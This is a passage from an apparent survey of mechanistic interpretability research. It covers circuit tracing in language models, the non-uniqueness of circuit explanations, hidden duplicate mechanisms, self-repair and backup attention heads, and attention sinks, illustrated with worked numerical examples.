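The network needs the lookup feature, or some step like it, even though it may look redundant. A feature fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature for sums of 5 read the two numbers directly and fired for both 1+4 and 2+3. The pairs 1+3 and 2+4 contain the same four numbers, so their weighted sums add up to the same total. At least one of them must therefore exceed the threshold too, and the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6.

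Interventions mostly confirmed the division of labour. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to match 9 plus 9. However, suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 would suggest 92, and they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

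Whether a path looks redundant can depend on what the researcher measures. Both wrong answers, 98 and 91, are in the nineties. Someone who recorded only whether the answer was in the nineties would have seen no change after removing the last-digit path.

The model also uses the last-digit path outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active when the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph shows a different method. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training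 data, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contains a two-step route, in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the "Texas" features. Unlike the paths in the addition example, both routes promote the same complete answer, so this prompt is a better candidate for redundancy.

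Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so it does use the intermediate step. *ADAG* cites work by Arora and colleagues, who used neurons to find very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, so the step is unlikely to be an artefact of transcoders.

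The swap is weaker evidence of how much the shortcut contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two-step route adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. After the swap, "Sacramento" gets 3 and "Austin" keeps 1, so "Sacramento" scores higher. If the contributions were reversed, "Austin" would score higher, but injecting the "California" features at several times their natural strength could still produce "Sacramento". To measure the shortcut, researchers would need to remove the "Texas" features without replacing them and see how much of the preference for "Austin" remains. Lindsey and colleagues' standard intervention doesn't quite do this, because it sets features to a negative multiple of their original value, which pushes against the answer.

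### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes are a common problem because they have an effect but no interpretation and no inputs. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

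The graphs also take the attention weights as given. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model answered "B", the option with 1945. The graph attributes this answer to a feature for the token after "(B", which was active on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation determined where the attention heads attended. The graphs also omit inactive features, though their inactivity may matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of active features can't show why they are off.

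The cross-layer transcoder also hides some repetition, which is a more awkward problem for questions about redundancy. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that the original model may have a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce one another.

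Transcoders also make the opposite error, because they split features as SAEs do. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, as Arora and colleagues did with sets of neurons, and by its *minimality* (how small it is). But more than one circuit might score well on both measures, and a single circuit might have more than one interpretation.

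Several explanations can fit even a network small enough to check by hand. One such network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An output above one half counts as 1.

| A | B | h₁ = max(0, A+B) | h₂ = max(0, A+B−1) | Output = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On one reading, h₁ represents "at least one input is 1" (true for the values 1 and 2), h₂ represents "both are 1", and the network outputs "the first but not the second". On another, h₁ already represents "exactly one input is 1" (true only for the value 1), and the network passes this on to the output. Both readings fit all four rows.

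An intervention can distinguish the two readings. If we take the run with inputs 0 and 1 and replace h₁ with 2, its value in the run with inputs 1 and 1, the output becomes 2, which counts as 1. The first reading predicts this, because "at least one" is true and "both" is still false. The second predicts 0, because "exactly one" is false for inputs 1 and 1.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such interventions always leave a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. One network computes XOR using two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, sets of connections to check. A large model has too many sets to check them all.

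They tried both of the usual ways to explain a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Many different circuits computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations. The second is to propose an algorithm, look for neurons that implement it, and test them with swaps like the one above. They proposed only two algorithms for XOR, and both passed every swap, each at several locations in the same network. So the interventions rule out some explanations, as in the worked example, but still leave more than one.

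These networks are tiny, and a model with billions of weights could be more or less constrained. But the result shows that a proposed circuit's perfect score is no evidence that an untested rival circuit would score worse, though this inference is common.

### When different circuits are one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested whether the models could copy a word from a prompt containing five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control that mixed all four. If a model copies rare words by a different mechanism than common ones, the circuits for the bands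 should differ.

ACDC, the algorithm used to find each circuit, goes through the model's connections one at a time. It replaces what a connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. Three runs for each of the five conditions in each of the five models gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for two from different bands. This gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, and the circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. A researcher who had compared only the connections might have concluded that rare words have a separate mechanism.

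Makou and colleagues then tested what the extra connections do. They took the connections that all five conditions shared, added those that only one band's circuit contained, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the original band. They also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

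Finding no difference means little if the method can't detect one, so they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after the other. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same procedure found that connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

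By their standard, two circuits are one mechanism if each works on the other's inputs, if their distinctive connections help equally in every word-frequency band, and if their internal states are interchangeable. This is a much better standard than overlap in wiring, but the results don't meet it perfectly. In the largest model, circuits for common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on common ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in most models when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. With mean ablation, the benefit to other bands in the largest model fell to 66 per cent of the benefit to the original band. That difference was not statistically significant, but the test was weak because the shared connections barely worked on their own under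 mean ablation.

The circuits may differ so much and still work because some connections are interchangeable. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy, while those common to at least three recovered nearly all of it. Suppose that a step needs either of two connections, like the OR gate min(1, A+B), and that each search keeps only one. The connections common to all five circuits may then include neither, so the step fails. But one of the two must appear in at least three of the five circuits, so the connections common to at least three will include it.

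This still doesn't show that the model has several complete routes for copying. Makou and colleagues consider it established that the search is unstable and that several equally good small circuits exist, but they consider real parallel routes in the model only possible. Another of their results counts against complete duplicate routes. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to less than 0.5% for the other six. A complete second route outside the circuit should have preserved some copying, unless corrupted values from the ablated circuit overwhelmed it. The interchangeable parts therefore seem to belong to one mechanism.

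The study also found a problem with a common way of measuring faithfulness, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search deleted. For the connections common to all five conditions, this more lenient test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A high score can therefore come largely from connections that aren't in the proposed circuit.

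### How a search for the smallest circuit loses duplicates

A search that rewards small circuits will tend to delete a duplicate mechanism even when the duplicate is real. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the answer, removing one makes the circuit smaller and barely changes the output, so the smaller circuit scores higher.

The two outputs don't have to match exactly, because the conversion from logits to probabilities flattens out when one token has a large lead. Suppose each mechanism gives the correct token a lead of 10 logits over its only rival. The model gives that token a probability of 99.995 per cent with one mechanism and practically 100 per cent with both. A search that compares probabilities would detect almost no difference, even though the second mechanism doubles the lead.

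*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) examines this problem in *parameter decomposition*, a method that divides the weights instead of the activations. The method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and trains the pieces so that as few as possible are needed on any input. The paper's version decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large remainder. As a safeguard, training requires the output to stay the same when an adversary switches off the remainder and any unneeded pieces. This doesn't protect duplicates, because switching off one copy makes no difference if the decomposition has kept the other.

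To check whether the method misses duplicates, the researchers built a small model that was certain to have them. The model had two attention layers and had to copy a number from one position to another. During training, they switched off each layer at random in 40 per cent of steps, but never both at once, so the model had to learn the task twice. They then ablated each piece the decomposition found, once in the full model and once in a stripped-down model containing only those pieces. If a piece has a hidden duplicate, ablating it should do little harm in the full model and more in the stripped-down one. Many of the attention pieces showed this pattern, so the decomposition had left their duplicates in the remainder.

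The results for language models were mixed. In a small transformer, Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted 1,638 pieces that handle CSS, the language for styling web pages, and found preliminary signs that some duplicates were missing. In a larger one, they found no sign of missing duplicates among the pieces that complete the common Python lines "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing these pieces suppressed the completions while leaving other text almost unchanged, and swapping the outputs of two pairs of pieces made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd". However, the test works only for the small fraction of pieces whose removal does almost no harm in the full model but clear harm in the stripped-down one.

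Missing a duplicate matters most when someone wants to remove a capability. Deleting every piece that a decomposition found could leave a working copy of a dangerous fact in the part it missed. The circuit would have correctly described one way the model can produce the answer, but not every place where the model stores the fact.

### When several descriptions can all be right

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique, a position philosophers of science call *explanatory pluralism*. Biologists, for example, describe an animal in terms of cells, organs or behaviour without having to choose between them. Pluralism works well when one description is a coarser version of the other. In the XOR network, we could treat h₁ and h₂ as a single unit that represents "exactly one input is 1". Copying both values from another run makes the output follow that run, so this description passes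 the swap test. It is compatible with "at least one but not both", which describes the inside of the same unit.

Two explanations can count as the same at one level of detail but not at another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test this by making variants of a network, changing parts that don't matter for the task, and checking whether a variant's activations are more similar to the original's than to another network's. The score is 1 if this happens no more often than chance and 0 if it always happens.

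Sun and Toneva tried the test on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their hand-written methods sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of networks with the same method scored high, pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting method with a counting method averaged 0.01. Whether the sorting methods are different algorithms or variations on the same idea depends on the level of detail. But when Sun and Toneva applied the test to language models, they made the variants by changing components outside a circuit that others had already found. If the circuit search had left out a duplicate, the test would have treated that duplicate as irrelevant too.

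Méloux and colleagues anticipate the pluralist reply. They call two explanations incompatible only if the two share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but differ in algorithm or location. Their rival explanations of XOR are incompatible in this sense, so pluralists can't reconcile them by saying they describe different levels. Méloux and colleagues also consider a more pragmatic position, which accepts any explanation that lets researchers predict or control the behaviour. For that purpose, any of several copying circuits may be good enough if researchers have tested it on the relevant inputs.

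The pragmatic position is less useful for claims about what a model represents on the way to an answer. An account of the Dallas prompt that contains only the shortcut predicts "Austin" as well as one that includes Texas, but it gives no reason to expect "Sacramento" when researchers swap Texas for California. The position also doesn't help with claims that something is absent. A circuit can predict every answer correctly and still be useless for deciding whether the model has another way to produce them, because the search for the circuit may have removed evidence of the alternative.

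## Backup components and apparent self-repair

Researchers found the best-known hidden backup in a language model when they removed the attention heads that produced an answer and the model still answered correctly. Other components seemed to have taken over. Later work confirmed that removing a component often reduces a model's performance by less than the component had contributed, but backup components explain only part of the difference.

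### The circuit for naming the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John going to the store that breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Two *induction heads* produce the same signal in a different way, using the output of *previous-token heads*. At the last token, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Three *name-mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two *negative name movers* also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, which Wang and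 colleagues thought might help the model hedge.

To check for copies they had missed, the researchers replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads now raised the logit of "Mary". They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the replacement and called them *backup name movers*.

The label "backup" describes what these heads did in a damaged model. In the intact model, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

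### Partial and noisy repair

Self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

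The researchers also found that late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is missing. When they ablated middle layers, this change and the compensation from later attention layers together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and accounted for almost all the compensation when the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32. Much of the self-repair in the study that named the Hydra effect therefore came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, rather than from other components taking over the missing layer's role.

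*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the study of self-repair from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

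Across a million tokens, many later heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, as did heads in other model families. The repair was usually partial, and for the same head it varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for removing the head, so the model predicted the token better without it. Self-repair appeared to occur even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, although this model runs attention and MLP in parallel within each layer, so no later head or MLP could compensate.

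### Normalisation rescales what is left

The explanation for these last-layer heads is the rescaling between the final stream and the logits. The model divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that helps to predict the right token often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S falls to a smaller value, S′, and the division magnifies everything that remains:

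change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, rather than by −0.5. More than half of the loss seems to have been repaired, even though no other component changed its output.

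The magnification also raises the logits of rival tokens. For example, a rival's logit of 13 rises to 13.26, while the correct token's logit falls to 14.79. The correct token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53, whereas it would have fallen to 1.5 if S had stayed the same. The magnification therefore restores only 0.03 of the lost lead.

This probably explains part of the disagreement about how much normalisation matters. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the correct token and found that normalisation offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they describe as rough. Later studies that measured a lead mostly found smaller contributions. The ablation method also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, S shrank on about 91 per cent of the tested tokens with resampling and on all of them with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that normalisation's contribution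 is a side effect of the ablation, though they had at first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally.

### Copy suppression and erasing neurons

One of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), has a much more general function. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" only because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that preserved only this mechanism kept 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

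In the sentence about Mary and John, the copied word is the correct answer, so suppressing it hurts the model's prediction. The name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary". When researchers remove the name movers, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, so "Mary" regains part of its lost logit. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. They found a different mechanism in the backup heads, which had no large negative effect before the removal and began to contribute after it.

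Single neurons can act in a similar way. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later neuron that responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the component also removes the input that makes the neuron fire, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference counts as self-repair. They call this *anti-erasure*. A few neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases where that head mattered most. In Pythia-160M, the repairing neurons varied with the prompt, and none was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

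### Two models with the same self-repair score

A component that merely stops opposing the right answer can get exactly the same score as a real backup. In the invented example below, a primary component adds 3 to the right answer's lead, and a second component responds when the primary is removed.

| | Primary | Second component | Everything else | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition, intact model | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
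| Opposition, primary removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup, intact model | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Backup, primary removed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In both models, the primary has a direct effect of 3 and removing it lowers the lead by only 1, so self-repair is 2. But only one model has a backup. In the building with two water pumps, the backup is the pump that starts when the pressure falls. The opposition in the other model is like a relief valve that lets water out at high pressure. If the main pump fails, the valve closes and the taps lose less pressure than expected, although no other pump has started.

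Removing both components distinguishes the opposition from the backup. Compared with removing the primary alone, it leaves the lead at 1 with the opposition but lowers it from 3 to 1 with the backup. Removing the primary and freezing the second component at its value in the intact model prevents the response, but doesn't distinguish the two, because the lead falls by a further 2 in both cases, from 1 to −1 with the opposition and from 3 to 1 with the backup.

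### Does the response depend on which heads are missing?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to search for backups. For each head, it measures how much removing that head changes the model's output probabilities, once in the intact model and once with a chosen primary set already removed. It then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the table, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 2, while the opposing component's shrinks from 2 to 0.

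They tested the method on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as the primary set. Removing these heads reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The ranking separated those eight from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Some agreement with the earlier labels is expected, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight by their direct effect after the same removal. A score close to that original criterion reached a higher AUROC of 0.971, but it requires knowing the two names in advance.

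The controls are more informative because they test whether any damage of this size would activate the same heads. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in the overall change to the output. When they used these as the primary set on new prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly below chance. So the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

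The matching is limited because it equates the damage left over after compensation, which for the name movers is only about 0.28. Their own contribution must have been much larger, since the backups alone made up 1.11, so removing the matched sets probably removed far less of the signal for "Mary" than removing the name movers did. The result also does not favour a spare over a released opposition, because a head that suppresses "Mary" would also respond only when the signal for "Mary" weakens.

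They also repeated the ablations with the normalisation factors frozen at their original values. The AUROC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. Normalisation had therefore been making unrelated heads look slightly like backups, and it accounts for about a fifth of the documented backups' growth.

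Freezing the eight documented backups after removing the name movers eliminated another 0.57 of the lead, and freezing the method's own top eight eliminated 0.90. As the table shows, freezing alone can't identify a spare, but it confirms that the response affects the answer. Evidence from other circuits is weaker. The score agreed with a freezing-based measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

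### The case for standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is usually an opposition already at work in the intact model. In their main experiment, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the fact they assert. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry a little over half of the effect on the verdict.

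They vary the core's signal in steps instead of deleting it. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 6, a dose of −1 sets it to 2, and a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, which indicates neither true nor false. On this scale, zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −2, well beyond the value for a false one, rather than removing the signal. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal already there.

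They then measure how much a later neuron or direction contributes to the correct verdict at each dose. A component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. What they found was closer to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose,

where *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is a fixed slope. A negative slope means that the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call such a component a *counterweight*. A positive slope makes it a *relay*. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion isn't a census of the models, since they had picked directions whose output favours or suppresses words connected with truth and falsity.

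The line predicted responses to intermediate doses reasonably well, but the researchers acknowledge that a curve fitted them better. The experiment does show that the response is gradual. The line's steepness also correlated with how closely the direction the core writes matches the direction the later component reads, which the researchers calculated from the weights alone. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they audited.

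The evidence of opposition is strong for the four counterweights the researchers feature, one per model. Each pushed against the correct verdict in the intact model, and the fitted lines put their contributions below zero even at a dose of 0, where the core favours neither verdict. Losing the core's signal therefore made them oppose the correct verdict less, but did not make them support it. They began to support it only when the researchers pushed the core towards the wrong verdict.

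### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues extend the argument to the circuit for Mary and John. They varied the signal from two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the linear law, all with negative slopes, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of those seven as backups. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was active all along. By contrast, Gong and colleagues describe the same branch of the circuit as dormant until the name movers fail.

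Part of the conflict comes from defining a counterweight by its negative slope, which a component can have without opposing the answer in the intact model. In the invented example, the backup contributes 0 when the primary is present and 2 when it is absent. If the change is gradual, the line has own = 2 and γ = −2, so the backup counts as a counterweight although it never opposes the answer. This also happens in practice with head 10.0, one of the three original name movers, which has a negative slope but supports "Mary" in the intact model.

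"Dormant" doesn't fit well either. By Gong and colleagues' figures, the eight backups made a combined direct contribution of 0.57 in the intact model, about a fifth of the lead, and about three times as much once the name movers were gone. As a group, then, they went from helping a little to helping more, rather than starting out idle or working against the answer. Some individual heads may still have started out in one of those ways, since a total can hide differences.

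The studies agree more on how the heads respond than on which heads matter most. Gong and colleagues also found that the response grew gradually as they removed more of the name movers, so there is little evidence that the heads switch on abruptly. In Ahmad and colleagues' measurements, head 10.7 has a slope of −0.89, nearly three times the combined slope of the five labelled backups. That would make suppression the main channel of repair, whereas McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the repair to it. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured direct contributions. Ahmad and colleagues left one name mover free to respond, swapped in signals for the other name, and measured total effects, which can overlap.

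Rushing and Nanda avoid both labels. They suggest that several heads can each do the same job, and that whichever comes first leaves a signal that the job is done, so later heads do less. On this account, a backup is an ordinary head that usually comes after another has done the job. As evidence, they cite an experiment that gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups began to move names, which suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same signal. But that stream doesn't yet contain the name movers' output, so for the backups the experiment amounted to removing the name movers and everything else in between.

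### Separating the channels as models grow

Measuring suppression and backup separately avoids having to choose one explanation for all repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the Mary and John task in models of several sizes. They ablate *retrieval heads*, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, and then account for all of the repair, meaning the difference between the contribution they removed and the loss in the output. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten of these heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. A reduction in copy suppression accounted for 0.32, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so.

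The balance varied widely across the six Pythia models they tested. The table gives their results, in logits, for three of them after ablations of similar size.

| | 410 million | 1 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Offset by weaker copy suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Offset by other heads and MLPs | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| Offset by normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
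| Loss in the output | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

The two smaller models ended up slightly better at the task after the damage. The smallest relied mainly on released suppression, while the model with 1 billion parameters relied entirely on other components. It is hard to account for both results with a single explanation of self-repair, because the two models come from the same family and were trained on the same data in the same order.

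The largest model recovered only about a third of what it had lost, partly because it had less suppression to remove. Copy-suppression heads took 1.1 logits off the right answer in the smallest intact model and 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in their middle layers and that suppression corrects the excess. They found that overshoot and suppression tended to develop together during training, but the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John".

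McGrath and colleagues had found that a 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70 per cent of its losses. Gupta and colleagues found that the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored about 32 per cent. The studies used different tasks, and one removed whole layers while the other removed selected heads, so neither figure applies to models of that size in general.

A small total change can also hide a large response from some heads. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the heads outside the ablated and suppressing sets together added only 0.07 logits. But when the researchers froze the 34 heads that had responded most helpfully, the loss grew by 0.30. Perhaps other heads were cancelling much of their help, a question Gupta and colleagues leave for future work. The 1-billion-parameter model had only one such helpful head, so a search for a single dominant backup might succeed there but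 fail in a larger model.

They also ran an experiment that bears on the dispute about counterweights. They hid the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads but left it in place elsewhere. Copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected if they read the retrieval signal directly. The backup heads hardly responded, although they had responded to the full ablation. In Pythia, suppression and backup are therefore different mechanisms, and the backup heads seem to respond to some wider change in the computation. This fits poorly with the idea that every compensating head is directly coupled to the component it compensates for. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, and nobody has run both experiments on the same model.

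These differences matter in practice because developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. *Quantisation* stores weights at lower precision, and *pruning* deletes parts. When Gupta and colleagues quantised the retrieval heads to 4 bits, 55 per cent of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91 per cent in the largest. In another model family, OPT, the share rose from 41 to 98 per cent. With pruning, repair declined with model size only when deletions were chosen to hit many of the top retrieval heads; random deletions showed no steady trend. These simulations used one templated task and deliberately spared the copy-suppression heads, but they are a reason not to assume that compression harmless in a small model will be harmless in a large one.

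### Damage that a model can meet in use

These experiments delete attention heads, which doesn't happen when a model is answering a user. Misspelled, missing or irrelevant words do occur in normal use, and Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models handle them in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained two small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8", using only clean sequences, and then corrupted some of the numbers. The larger model still gave the right continuation about half the time with 40 per cent of the numbers corrupted. Garg and Beck also tested five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words.

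Garg and Beck copied activations from a clean run into the corrupted one to find where recovery happens. In the first layer of the larger of the two small models, this helped about 20 times as much at a corrupted position as at a clean one. A few layers later the clean positions mattered more, and by the end nearly all the effect was at the position that produces the answer. They describe this as a two-phase process of repair. But the first phase is close to inevitable, because the two inputs differ only at the corrupted positions, and any information that affects the answer has to reach the final position eventually.

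Their ablations didn't reveal a group of heads dedicated to recovery. Removing half or all of the eight heads in a single layer left accuracy on corrupted sequences close to normal, on average across layers. This is weak evidence that no such group exists, because an average can hide one important layer and other layers may have compensated for the missing heads. A simpler explanation for much of the recovery is that the input itself is redundant. In a sequence that rises by 2, every neighbouring pair shows the rule, so the model's ordinary mechanism can often find it in the numbers that remain, without any backup.

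Successful recovery also seems to depend partly on the state of the input early in the network. In the five language models, a linear probe on the first layer's output for the corrupted prompt predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.78. Training can improve recovery. After Garg and Beck fine-tuned the larger of the small models on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, it tolerated 90 per cent corruption at the same accuracy and performed almost as well as before on clean sequences.

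None of this shows that the heads that respond when researchers remove other heads also help with damaged text. To show that a head serves as a backup in use, researchers would need to find natural inputs on which the primary heads contribute little, check that the candidate contributes more on those inputs, and show that removing it then makes the answer worse. The nearest existing evidence comes from Rushing and Nanda, who report that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small sometimes move names on ordinary text, with nothing removed. These heads are therefore working parts of the intact model, and "backup" describes their role only in sentences where the name movers have already moved the name.

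## Attention, tokens and layers that seem to do nothing

Some parts of a trace look idle on nearly every input, unlike the backup name movers. Attention heads put most of their attention on the first token, image models produce huge activations on patches of blank background, engineers can delete whole layers with little loss in performance, and some tokens have no content. Some of these parts are idle, but others store information or compute with it.

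### Heads that attend to the first token

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. They also found that 80 per cent of the model's heads give that token an average weight above 0.3. Researchers call a token that attracts this much attention an *attention sink*. The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Because it comes first, it contains nothing about the words that follow, so the attention it receives looks wasted.

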